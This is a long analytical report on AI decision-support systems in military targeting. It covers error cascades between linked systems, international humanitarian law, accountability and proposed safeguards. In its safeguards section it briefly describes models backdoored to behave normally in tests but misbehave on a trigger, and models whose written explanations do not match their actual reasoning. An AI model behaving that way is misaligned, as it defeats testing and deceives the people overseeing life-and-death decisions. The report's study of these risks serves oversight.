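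Some members of Congress have tried to obtain better information. A draft amendment by Representative Yassamin Ansari (2026) would require a report on whether AI systems had produced false positives, false negatives or other errors, what the consequences were, and whether any system had selected targets or authorised attacks without real-time human confirmation. The answers would reveal a faulty detection or a missing approval, but would be less likely to reveal a case in which every system worked, every person approved, and a wrong label passed from one system to the next. To find such a case, investigators would have to ask what each system received from the one before it.

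### Ukraine

The best evidence that linking can make targeting faster comes from Ukraine. In 2022 The Times reported that GIS Arta, Ukrainian software that sends target locations to nearby artillery, had cut the time between finding a target and firing from 20 minutes to about one. The figure came from people who favoured the system, and the conditions behind it are unclear. A large saving is still plausible, because a crew that receives coordinates by data link does not have to wait for a chain of radio calls. Most of this saving does not require AI, since GIS Arta mainly matches a reported target to a gun that can reach it, which software can do with ordinary rules.

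AI now does more of the search for targets. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that its Avengers software finds about 12,000 Russian vehicles and weapons a week in drone video. According to the ministry, the software's output goes to Delta, a shared map of the battlefield. The weekly figure does not show how many detections were wrong or how many led to attacks, and it may count the same tank more than once if several drones film it.

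Claims about accuracy often concern technology other than decision-support systems. In a 2025 CSIS report on AI-enabled warfare in Ukraine, Kateryna Bondar estimated that AI guidance had raised the share of small attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. This software steers the drone after a pilot has chosen a target, often when jamming has cut the radio link. It makes the drone more likely to hit whatever the pilot selected, even if the pilot misidentified it.

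Staff from XVIII Airborne Corps ran a centre in Wiesbaden, Germany, that shared American intelligence with Ukraine. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Maven had supported Ukraine's war effort. In 2025, the newspaper reported that Ukrainian officers received lists of coordinates for Russian positions, sorted by priority, over a secure network. To protect its sources, the US side did not tell them how it had found each position.

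Lieutenant General Mykhailo Zabrodskyi, who represented Ukraine in Wiesbaden, recalled asking why his side should trust the target lists. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, the American commander, told him not to worry about how the Americans had found a target, to trust that the shot would hit, and to report back if the Ukrainians did not like the results.

A named general describes a handover that deliberately removed provenance, which could hide an error. Yet the arrangement seems to have worked well. The Ukrainians fired precise rockets at many of the positions, with considerable success, and could see afterwards whether a command post or an ammunition depot had been there. That gave them an independent check on the quality of the lists, though only after the strike. It also helped that most of the targets were military sites near the front or behind Russian lines, where a wrong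 location was more likely to waste a rocket than to kill civilians.

Ukraine has unusually good data on results because it awards units points for strikes that they can confirm on video. Researchers could use this footage to compare targets that software found with those that people found. They would need to account for missing strikes, since units have no reason to submit videos of their mistakes.

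### Whether AI-assisted targeting reduces civilian harm

Supporters of AI-assisted targeting expect it to protect civilians, for example by keeping no-strike lists up to date and comparing a wider range of weapons. According to a December 2023 report in The Guardian, the Israeli military said that the Gospel enabled precise attacks that did great damage to Hamas with minimal harm to noncombatants.

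The overall results in Gaza are hard to reconcile with "minimal harm". The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported in 2025 that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year. The Gaza health ministry had then counted about 53,000 deaths in total, so named fighters made up roughly 17 percent of the dead. The Israeli military disputed the figures, and the true share of fighters was probably higher because the database left out fighters Israel had not identified. Even a much higher share would still mean a very large number of civilian deaths. But these totals cover every kind of attack and cannot show what would have happened without the software, so a defender of the Gospel could argue that the same campaign with older methods would have killed more people.

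Critics also cannot conclude from the rise in civilian deaths in Somalia that Maven made strikes more dangerous, or from the lack of evidence for a benefit that there was none. There were only 47 strikes there in 2018. Suppose that one in ten harmed civilians, or about five. If Maven had halved that risk, the number would have been two or three. A difference that small could easily arise by chance, so even a large benefit might not have shown up in a year of data.

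Whether AI improves identification depends on whether it replaces human analysts or assists them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in snow. At those rates, replacing an analyst with the software would have increased errors, but giving it to an analyst who still looked at each image might have reduced them. Newer models are probably more accurate.

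Assessments of civilian harm also depend on whether one counts deaths per strike or total deaths. If better information reduced civilian deaths per strike by 30 percent but faster staff work doubled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 40 percent. An armed force could then accurately cite the lower rate, and its critics the higher total. Which measure is fairer depends on what the extra strikes achieved, for example whether they shortened the war.

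The war with Iran is the first with enough AI-supported strikes to test whether AI changes the risk to civilians. If one strike in 100 harmed civilians, 13,000 strikes would include about 130 such cases, and halving the risk would leave about 65, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The test would have to compare strikes on similar targets, because forces may use AI most on targets that are easiest to identify, or on those that appear with little warning. It would also need a record of what Maven contributed to each strike. The Pentagon should have much of this information in Maven.

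## Legal duties and responsibility when many systems contribute

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), the lawfulness of an attack depends mainly on what the people behind it knew and did beforehand. Neither a complete record of the strike nor the number of civilians killed is enough by itself to show whether it was lawful. Linked AI-DSS make lawfulness harder to judge because they spread the relevant knowledge among people who may never speak to each other.

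### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rules on attacks are mostly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. If attackers doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must assume that the person is. Proportionality prohibits an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm.

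In the farm example, the wrong label "artillery" affects all three. A farmer's harvester is not a military objective, so the law forbids attacking it even if the farmhouse is empty. The label also makes the strike look more valuable than it is, and the missing video of the mattresses makes the expected harm look smaller, so a lawyer could weigh the two carefully and still misjudge both.

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value" that some armed forces use. If the estimated number of civilian deaths is below this value, an officer may be able to approve the strike without asking a more senior one. The cutoff is a policy threshold and does not replace the legal test, which has no fixed limit. Suppose the cutoff is three and the estimate for the farmhouse is zero, although five people are inside. With a correct estimate, the decision would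 have gone to a more senior commander, so the error also removes that review.

Dorsey also warns that a casualty estimate from the previous phase can anchor the commander's own judgement, even if new information points elsewhere.

### What the duty to verify covers

Article 57 of the protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the duty to verify extends beyond the officer who gives final approval. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, examines what this duty requires when a force uses an AI-DSS. Someone first decides which class of people or objects is a lawful target, such as the members of an armed group. Staff or developers choose the method and features for sorting people into that class. The system and its operator then classify each person, and someone has to identify and locate those they select. Wolf argues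 that the duty covers all these stages because a mistake at any of them can lead to an attack on civilians.

One of Wolf's examples is NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The planners had mistaken the embassy for a different building, and nobody had judged the embassy itself to be a lawful target. Any legal work they had done on the intended target therefore did not protect the people in the embassy.

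In ordinary combat, soldiers usually have to establish either that a person belongs to the enemy or that he is a particular individual. Wolf points out that a force using AI-DSS may have to establish both, as Israel reportedly did with Lavender and Where's Daddy. A Where's Daddy alert that a man has come home is not evidence that he is a militant, so it cannot corroborate his Lavender score. If each system were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right in only 81 percent of cases.

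In an example from Wolf, a person who fully matches a profile has a 99 percent probability of being a lawful target, but only half of the real targets match it fully. If the force accepts a 90 percent match, it finds more real targets but also flags more civilians. An engineer might set this match threshold months before an attack, and on Wolf's reading, setting it would still be part of verification.

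"Feasible" is usually taken to mean practicable or practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf interprets this as weighing the civilians a precaution would save against its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. Halving the error rate would remove 100 mistakes from every 1,000 proposed targets if 20% are wrong, but only five if 1% are wrong. The same precaution could therefore be a legal duty in the first case and optional in the second.

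### Whether two agreeing systems are two sources

IHL does not set a minimum number of sources. The ICRC recommends that users cross-check an AI-DSS against all other reasonably available intelligence and never make it the sole basis for a legal assessment. Checking one AI-DSS against another that uses the same photograph would hardly meet that recommendation.

According to Wolf, a person can check a system's output by re-examining the data the system used or by applying a feature it did not use. The same distinction applies when a second system does the checking, so if two systems with the same input agree, they are best counted as one source examined twice.

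Checking one more feature of the people on a target list does not always remove many errors. Officers reportedly checked only that the people on Lavender's list were men. If 3,700 names were wrong and nine in ten of those people were men, the check would have removed only 370 errors.

The earlier invented example shows why a commander needs to know about shared inputs. Suppose she can add a third check, independent of systems A and B, that keeps 90 percent of true flags and 5 percent of false ones.

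| Relationship between A and B | Flags before the third check | Flags after it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 81 true, about 25 false | 73 true, about 1 false |
| Shared data | 81 true, 297 false | 73 true, about 15 false |

The check removes eight valid targets in both cases. It also removes about 24 false flags if the systems are independent and about 282 if they share data, although sharing also gives staff more flags to check. Under Wolf's test, the case for requiring the check is much stronger when the systems share data. A commander who doesn't know whether A and B share data cannot tell how much protection the check would give, so she cannot properly judge whether the law requires it.

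### What a reasonable commander must know

Courts judge commanders by what was reasonable at the time. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, trace this standard to the Nuremberg trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic. The tribunal held that the destruction he ordered was not criminal because he had relied on his judgement and the information he had. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test to proportionality in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

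To meet this test, a commander probably needs to know at least which original sources support the recommendation, whether the agreeing systems share any of them, how often this combination of systems has been right in similar conditions, and how old the data are. She does not need to understand how a neural network works. She can leave the details to her staff, but someone on the staff must be able to answer these questions. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote, in a passage Wolf quotes, that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence.

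In Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, Holland Michel writes that users need to know a system's uncertainties, assumptions and biases. For example, software that marks any aircraft flying towards a base at more than 300 knots as a threat will also mark airliners. Users who know about this assumption can allow for it.

If nobody knows whether two systems share data, a reasonable commander would treat their agreement as weak evidence. She could ask for another check or wait. If the suspected gun is shelling her troops, she may have to accept more uncertainty, which the standard allows. Trabucco and Larsen argue that she must disregard a system that repeatedly proves unreliable, even if her superiors have ordered its use.

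Time pressure is a weaker excuse when the armed force has created it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party cannot deliberately shorten the time for verification and then use the lack of time to excuse failing to take precautions. This seems right for strikes that could have waited, but it is less clear for a missile battery that has one minute to respond.

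Responsibility is harder to assign when one part of an organisation knows something that another does not. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that US intelligence analysts had known for years that database records relevant to the Minab school were out of date. They conclude that commanders should have known of the risk. This is a good argument about the armed force as a whole, but it is weaker against a particular commander unless someone had warned her or she had another reason to doubt the records.

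Linked systems could also change what people consider reasonable. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that rapid operations will become normal, and that lawyers will then accept fewer precautions and more civilian harm. Trabucco and Larsen expect better technology to raise the certainty people demand of targeting decisions. Both could happen, for example if investigators expected more accurate identification but accepted a three-minute review as normal. In either case, commanders would still have to take every feasible precaution.

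### Whether existing law is enough

Bo and Dorsey (2024) argue in *The 'Need' for Speed* that AI-DSS have escaped close regulation partly because people assume they merely assist. When officers have too many targets and too little time, they may exercise little judgement even if they approve every strike. Bo and Dorsey also point to action bias, the tendency to act even when waiting would give a better result. A long list of targets may therefore itself lead to more strikes.

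Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, extend this to the whole targeting cycle, with Israel's reported use of AI-DSS as the case study. They argue that these systems are increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally important decisions. Much of their evidence is reporting on Gaza, which better supports claims about how the law could fail than claims about how often it does.

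Wolf is more concerned with precautions that do not depend on the operator, such as choosing better features or measuring the error rate before use. He also sees no inherent reason why an AI-DSS must make more false identifications than people do. The two approaches partly conflict, because Wolf wants commanders to quantify and weigh errors, while Dorsey warns that numbers can displace legal and moral judgement. Numbers seem more useful for verification, since whether an object is a howitzer is a question of fact, but an error rate cannot be used to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

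Others see less need for new legal duties. IHL binds the people who plan and approve attacks, whatever tools they use. A commander who may not attack a farm based on one careless scout's report may not attack it based on an unreliable program's output either. Trabucco and Larsen note that people still assess the information and authorise the attack, and that targeting already depends heavily on technology. *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (Lieber Institute, 2024) reports that Israeli experts said the military used its systems only at the very preliminary stages of creating and authorising a target.

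AI-DSS may also help commanders comply with the law. The ICRC worries about cascading errors, but says careful use could allow quicker and fuller analysis of information and reduce the risk to civilians. Developers could build tools that track civilian movements, warn forces that civilians are present or recognise protective emblems. The law can also require more of commanders who have better tools. The committee that reviewed the NATO bombing said commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. If software could have found the video of the mattresses in seconds, it would be hard to argue that looking for it was infeasible.

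This reply is convincing about who has the duties but less so about whether those people can carry them out, because a commander can be bound by a rule without having the information she needs to follow it. Using a system only at the start of the process doesn't solve this, since the first label can influence every later review.

### Legal review under Article 36

States also have a duty that applies before any particular attack. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. "Means" covers weapons and related equipment, and "method" covers how forces use them. (The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews new weapons under its own rules.)

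Lawyers disagree about whether AI-DSS fall under this article. Bo and Dorsey think they do not fit squarely within the terms "weapons, means and methods", but that their effects can be comparable and deserve legal review. The ICRC says states must include an AI-DSS in the legal review if it forms part of a weapon system or of the process in which forces expect to use one.

Klaudia Klonowska has proposed four criteria, which Trabucco and Larsen summarise. A reviewer would ask whether the system could make it harder for a state to comply with IHL, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it gives commanders actionable intelligence, and whether its developers intend it to contribute to effects on the battlefield. A tool that ranks targets and recommends weapons would probably meet all four, but a shared spreadsheet probably would not, even though staff may use it to pass along the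 same targets.

Trabucco and Larsen reply that armed forces already test new systems extensively when they buy them, and could add a legal review suited to software that is not a weapon. They accept that ordinary procurement tests may focus less on IHL. Much of that testing is secret, so outsiders can't tell how well it works.

Whatever the review is called, testing each tool separately can miss a fault in the connection between them. If reviewers tested systems A and B from the invented example one at a time, they would write the same reports whether the systems' errors were independent or came from shared data. To find out which, they would have to run both systems on the same objects and compare the mistakes.

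Separate reviews are still useful. A reviewer who examines the detection model's output could notice that the model discards the second-best label, and might also find poor training data or a misleading display. But whether the missing label matters depends on who receives the output and what else they can see.

An update to A can cause a similar problem, because the review of B may no longer describe what B's users receive, even though B hasn't changed. Suppose B's reviewers tested it when A passed on only its strong flags, which included 60 valid targets and 99 other objects. If the systems' errors were independent, B would keep 54 true flags and about five false ones, so 92 percent would be right. A's developers then lower the threshold, and A also passes on its weak flags. B now keeps 81 true flags and about 25 false ones, so the share that is right falls to 77 percent.

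The ICRC says a state must update its review whenever someone uses an AI-DSS in a new way or modifies it in a way that changes its function or effects. A's new threshold clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether B needs another review, but a sensible reading of "effects" would include effects on systems further down the chain. A new data link should also trigger a review if it changes which targets people see or makes two systems share a source. A security patch that leaves the outputs unchanged should not require a review.

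Reviewing every possible combination would be impractical, because ten tools can form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, and Maven's users can choose among algorithms themselves. Reviewers could instead treat the connected process as a method of warfare and examine the combinations that a force intends to use. This fits the ICRC's view that a review should cover AI-DSS within the process that leads to the use of a weapon, but states have not generally agreed to it.

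### Criminal fault in the strike on the farm

Suppose the strike on the farm goes ahead and kills the family. Suppose also that the photograph was three weeks old, but the company that supplied it had entered the delivery date as the date of the image. Several people contributed to the strike, but a court would have to examine what each of them knew.

| Contributor | Mistake | What would suggest a crime |
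|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Gave an old photograph a new date | Falsified the date knowing it would lead to an attack on civilians |
| Developer | Passed on only the highest-scoring label | Knew this would cause such an attack and intended to assist it |
| Analyst | Accepted "artillery" without opening the photograph | Recognised the harvester and confirmed the label anyway |
| Commander | Approved without asking about the sources | Knew the target was civilian, or perhaps knowingly ignored a serious risk |

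The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent. The Statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge, and many lawyers read it as excluding recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk). The trial judges in the Galić case accepted recklessness but not simple carelessness. National military law may punish lesser faults, such as neglect of duty. On the facts in the table, the analyst and the commander were at most careless, so a war crimes conviction is unlikely.

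Trabucco and Larsen conclude that a commander could not escape responsibility for an unlawful attack merely by saying that an AI-DSS had recommended it. The case against her would be much stronger if she had been told that only 21 percent of the flags were right and had approved all of them without another check.

Command responsibility does not fill the gap either. Under this doctrine, a superior can be guilty if she knew or should have known about her subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But a program cannot commit a crime, and an analyst's honest mistake is not one, so there may be no crime for the superior to answer for.

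### State responsibility and blame for the last approver

A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, whether or not anyone proves that a particular officer intended to harm civilians, and it may have to pay compensation for violations.

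The state is still not responsible for every mistake, because the duty to verify requires feasible efforts, not a perfect result. If the armed force did everything feasible and the farm still looked like an artillery position, the strike may have been a lawful mistake. But a tribunal could consider together failures that would be too small, or too widely spread, to convict anyone. For example, the force may have bought software that dropped the second label, failed to test it with other systems, and given reviewers three minutes for each target.

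A private contractor's conduct does not automatically count as the state's, but it can if the contractor exercises governmental authority or acts under the state's direction or control. Even if it doesn't count, the state remains responsible for its own decision to use a photograph without checking the date. An ally that receives a target list still has a duty to verify it, and the state that supplied the list may share responsibility if it knowingly assisted an unlawful attack.

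The aftermath of the embassy bombing in Belgrade shows the difference between individual and state responsibility. The committee that reviewed the campaign advised against holding the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The United States still apologised and paid compensation, though it called its payment to the victims voluntary. Such payments often depend on politics, because few courts can compel a state to answer for an attack.

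Public and disciplinary blame may not match legal responsibility. The commander's approval is a single act with a name and a time, while the choices that shaped it may lie in old contracts, secret tests and software settings. After the Iran Air shootdown, for instance, one officer received a censure that was later withdrawn, although investigators had also recommended changes to the displays and training.

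Holland Michel argues that an operator cannot be fully blamed for assumptions and uncertainties that nobody disclosed to them. But designers may have legal protection, or may never have seen the fault in testing, and the leaders who chose the system are unlikely to be court-martialed. He calls the result an accountability gap. Woodcock and Dorsey add that complex systems make it harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it.

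A fair inquiry would ask what the commander could have found out with reasonable effort, and who decided what she would see. It might find her partly at fault because she had three hours and never asked about the sources. It should also examine the people who set the thresholds and the pace of review, since Article 57 applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them. If the armed force punishes only the commander, the software will continue to drop the second label in future cases.

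## Safeguards and how far they work

Developers could fix one fault in the farm example by making a small change so that the detection model passes on its second-best label as well as its best one. No single measure works against every kind of error. Researchers have tested a few safeguards in civilian software, but there is little public evidence of how they perform in a wartime headquarters.

### Keeping track of sources

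Provenance records guard against false corroboration. With each detection, the software would store an identifier for the original photograph, the time the sensor took it, the version of every model that processed it and the names of the people who accepted the detection. If two systems reported a howitzer in the same place, the software could compare the identifiers. If both reports came from one photograph, the screen would show one source instead of two. In the invented example with systems A and B, an officer would then expect 21 percent of the flags to be right, not 77 percent.

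The best test evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who succeeded in containing false statements among language-model agents. Their result does not show how people would respond to a warning that two reports share a source.

Secrecy is probably the largest obstacle to telling recipients where a report came from. The US officers in Wiesbaden hid from Ukraine how they had found each target. An agency could give each source a random code, so that recipients could tell when two reports shared a source without learning what it was.

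Provenance records also depend on the accuracy of what people enter. If a supplier labels a three-week-old photograph with yesterday's date, the record will show it as recent. The identifiers also will not show that two models were trained on the same faulty images.

### Passing doubt forward

When a system passes on only its best guess, the recipient can't tell a weak guess from a strong one. The simplest remedy is to send the scores for all the labels. Many classifiers scale their scores to add up to one. If "artillery" gets 0.48 and "farm machinery" gets 0.45, anyone who sees both numbers knows that the model could barely separate them.

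Nobody can study a model's confidence scores for thousands of objects, so *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, proposes using the scores to decide how many human checks each target gets. The two inputs to their design, from about 2022, are the model's confidence and the risk tolerance that the commander sets on a dial. Each can be low, moderate or high, which gives nine rules. Human involvement is greatest when both are low and least when both are high.

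The categories overlap, so a small change in a score does not abruptly change how staff handle the target. In one example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half moderate and half high, and a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate. Four of the nine rules then apply with equal weight, and the controller averages their results.

At the highest setting of human oversight, a person verifies the output of every stage. At the lowest, software handles every stage until an officer validates the target and authorises the strike. In between, a person steps in only if the model's confidence is too low, or the assessed risk of unintended harm too high, to meet a strict threshold.

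Lowrance and colleagues had not tested the design when they published it. The design would probably catch a harvester that scored 0.48 as artillery, but not one that scored 0.96 because it stood under netting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that tools generally do not yet exist to detect such failures automatically or alert operators when an output is more likely to be wrong. A commander under attack might also turn the dial up, removing most of the checks. The last officer would then have a finished plan and little else to go on, much like the commander in the farm example.

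A track record would be more useful than a raw score. For system A, it would show that 38 percent of strong flags and 7 percent of weak ones were correct in similar conditions. To calculate these rates, a force has to find out the truth about a sample of objects, including some it did not attack.

### Testing the systems together

A joint test can find shared errors that separate tests miss, and it does not need to be large. Out of 1,000 objects known to be harmless, A and B would both wrongly flag about 30 in the shared-data case, compared with two or three if their errors were independent.

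Testers can also plant a known error at the start of the process, such as a harvester labelled "howitzer", and track how far it spreads. Chen and colleagues did this with software alone. Running the same exercise in a headquarters would also test the screens and the staff.

The main drawback of testing is that it must be repeated, since any update can change how the systems interact. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want other units to work as closely with developers as XVIII Airborne Corps has. This makes frequent testing easier but also brings more frequent changes to test.

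Tests are less effective at detecting sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that an adversary could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but attacks the wrong side when a trigger appears. Research suggests that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including testers' attempts to provoke it.

### An independent reviewer with enough time

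A second opinion is most useful when the reviewer starts from something the first person or system did not use. An analyst could look at the photograph before seeing the label, or check recent drone video instead of the photograph. In the breast-screening studies, hiding the first reader's decision from the second had a modest benefit.

A minimum time for such reviews works best together with a limit on nominations. With a 20-minute minimum, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example could handle 480 nominations a day. If the commander allows 1,000 a day, the queue grows daily, and so does the pressure to drop the minimum. Lowrance and colleagues would instead increase capacity by letting several officers at any headquarters that shares the area authorise strikes. That keeps the queue short, although a more distant officer may know less about the farm.

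A minimum review time does not ensure that an officer examines a target, because the officer can leave the file open for 20 minutes and read something else. Some airports test whether baggage screeners are paying attention by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays. A headquarters could test officers in the same way with false targets, provided that software reliably removes them before anyone fires.

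### Logs, recalls and disconnection

A log of what each person saw and did helps investigators after a mistake. Blanchard and Bruun count audit trails among the measures from the autonomous-weapons debate that also suit AI-DSS. In linked systems, logs can also help staff respond to faults before an attack. If engineers discover that a software update makes a system mistake harvesters for artillery, staff can find every target that depended on the update and suspend any not yet attacked.

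Such a log has to include what the software left out, like the discarded label. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to keep AI systems' reasoning in a form people can read. They add that this reasoning should be faithful, because a language model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

Staff then need to be able to disconnect the faulty model while the rest of the network keeps running. Cutting a link partly returns analysts to the "eight disconnected screens" that Stanley told Congress they used before Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that pressure to cut staff could make armed forces less resilient when an AI-DSS fails. A team of 20 can't take over work that once needed 2,000, so it would have to strike fewer targets until the model was repaired. Regular practice without the model would at least show how many targets the team could handle.

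Recalls and disconnection limit the number of later mistakes, but someone has to notice the first one.

### One doubtful target with these measures in place

The table compares two versions of the case, both assuming that the headquarters has adopted all of these measures when a satellite photographs the farm. In both, the object is a harvester and a family is in the farmhouse.

| Stage | Harvester in the open | Harvester under netting |
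|---|---|---|
| Detection | Scores of 0.48 and 0.45 send the photograph to an analyst | A score of 0.96 for "artillery" raises no doubt |
| Comparing sources | Two "howitzer" reports use the same photograph and count as one | A radio signal 300 metres away counts as a second source |
| Independent review | Drone video shows people carrying mattresses into the house | Cloud has kept drones away, and the photograph has a false recent date |
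| Approval | The commander sees one doubtful source and a family | The commander sees two sources and no warning |

The analyst would probably rule out the harvester in the open as a target. If the photograph were too blurred for the analyst to tell what it showed, staff would have two more reasons to stop at later stages.

The harvester under netting could pass every check, because the model is confident but wrong, the radio signal is independent but comes from something else, and the date is false. A further rule might save the family by requiring the collateral damage estimate to read "unknown", not "zero", if nobody has watched the farmhouse recently. The commander would then have a reason to wait for the cloud to clear.

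The number of checks matters less than whether they rely on the same evidence. Suppose four checks each stop 60 percent of the false targets that reach them. If their errors are independent, about three of every 100 false targets get through all four. But suppose three of the checks use the same photograph, and the first stops 60 percent while the other two each stop only 10 percent of the false targets that reach them. Even if the fourth check uses new video and still stops 60 percent, about 13 of every 100 get through.

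### What the US autonomy directive covers

The Pentagon's main policy in this area is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Lawfare notes that the directive bans no type of weapon. It sets out when a system needs an extra review before development.

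The 2023 edition of the directive does not cover most AI-DSS because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, as the Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) explains in *The End of the Loop*. DiNapoli gives the example of three tools that the Army linked at Project Convergence in 2020. TITAN combined data from many sensors, Prometheus used TITAN's data to recognise threats and generate coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched those coordinates with weapons. Together they covered most of the path from sensor to strike, but the directive does not govern them because none is a weapon system.

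Other law and policy still apply, including international humanitarian law and the general AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. But the department has few people to put those principles into practice. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports on an audit of the office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022. By February 2026, the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

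On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should count as a weapon system. This would bring tools like Prometheus under the directive, but it might also bring in much ordinary planning software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) identifies the same difficulty with the definitions, since autonomy may in future lie in a network of connected platforms rather than in any single weapon.

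The standard is also vague. In 2016 US diplomats described it as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgement depends on the situation. DiNapoli prefers to require "meaningful human control", which he says exists if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes. By that definition, the commander in the farm example would not have meaningful control, because she could stop the strike but could not understand how the target had reached her.

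### Bills before Congress

Congress was still working on its annual defence bill in early December 2026. Both chambers' versions from the summer would extend some rules to AI decision-support systems, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

The House version would order the Pentagon to revise the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the wording, which covers systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, called this a "big change". The revised policy would have to address traceability, testing, training and human intervention, but the Pentagon would write the details.

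The Senate version is more specific. It would sort autonomous weapons and targeting AI into two risk levels, test them in realistic conditions, train staff to question their outputs, and record their failures. Commanders would need "ultimate human responsibility", which includes being able to supervise or stop the use of force "by the system". That wording suits a weapon better than a program that only recommends targets. The commander of the farm strike could have stopped the strike at any time, so she might meet much of the definition.

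Several senators also introduced separate bills. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require staff to send uncertain or unusual outputs for further human review, which comes close to passing uncertainty on to the next step. Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Mark Kelly's would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions.

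The proposals cover testing and record-keeping well. According to Just Security, they do not specify how much time or information a reviewer needs, or address the pace of operations or the risks that AI introduces before the final decision. Most of the reporting rules concern technical failures, so a strike that killed a family might not count as an incident if all the software worked as designed.

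Rules also depend on legislators asking about them. When NOTUS asked Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, about AI in the war with Iran, he said he was "not looking for detail like that".

### NATO, the UN and other agreements

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use, which apply to AI-DSS as well as weapons. One is traceability, and another is governability, which includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments are general, and each member decides how to carry them out. Britain did so in a 2024 defence directive on dependable AI, which also covers more than weapons.

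International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Since 2016 a group of governmental experts has met in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN hoped for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but that summer states still disagreed about how to define these weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI more broadly in December 2024, and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have also addressed it.

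Blanchard and Bruun note that the resolution, the REAIM documents and the Geneva group's principles all leave responsibility with people, not machines. Agreement on this has not produced binding rules. Reuters reported that at the February 2026 REAIM summit in Spain, 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and China did not.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement included this agreement. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement would require little, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is involved in the decision.

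| Rule or agreement | Does it cover AI-DSS? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition | Mostly not | Binds the Pentagon, with an update ordered in June |
| House defence bill | Yes, by ordering new Pentagon rules | Pending |
| Senate defence bill | Yes, for AI in targeting | Pending |
| NATO principles | Yes, in general terms | Political commitment |
| UN expert group in Geneva | Outside its main subject | No treaty |
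| REAIM declarations | Yes, as part of military AI | Non-binding |
| US-China understanding | Apparently | Reported orally, no published text |

### Limits set by suppliers

AI companies can restrict how customers use their models, but the best-known restrictions would not have prevented the strike on the farm. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. Neither restriction covers a model that summarises intelligence or ranks targets for a person to approve. NOTUS cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Anthropic's software to plan thousands of bombings in Iran, even after officials announced a ban on the company.

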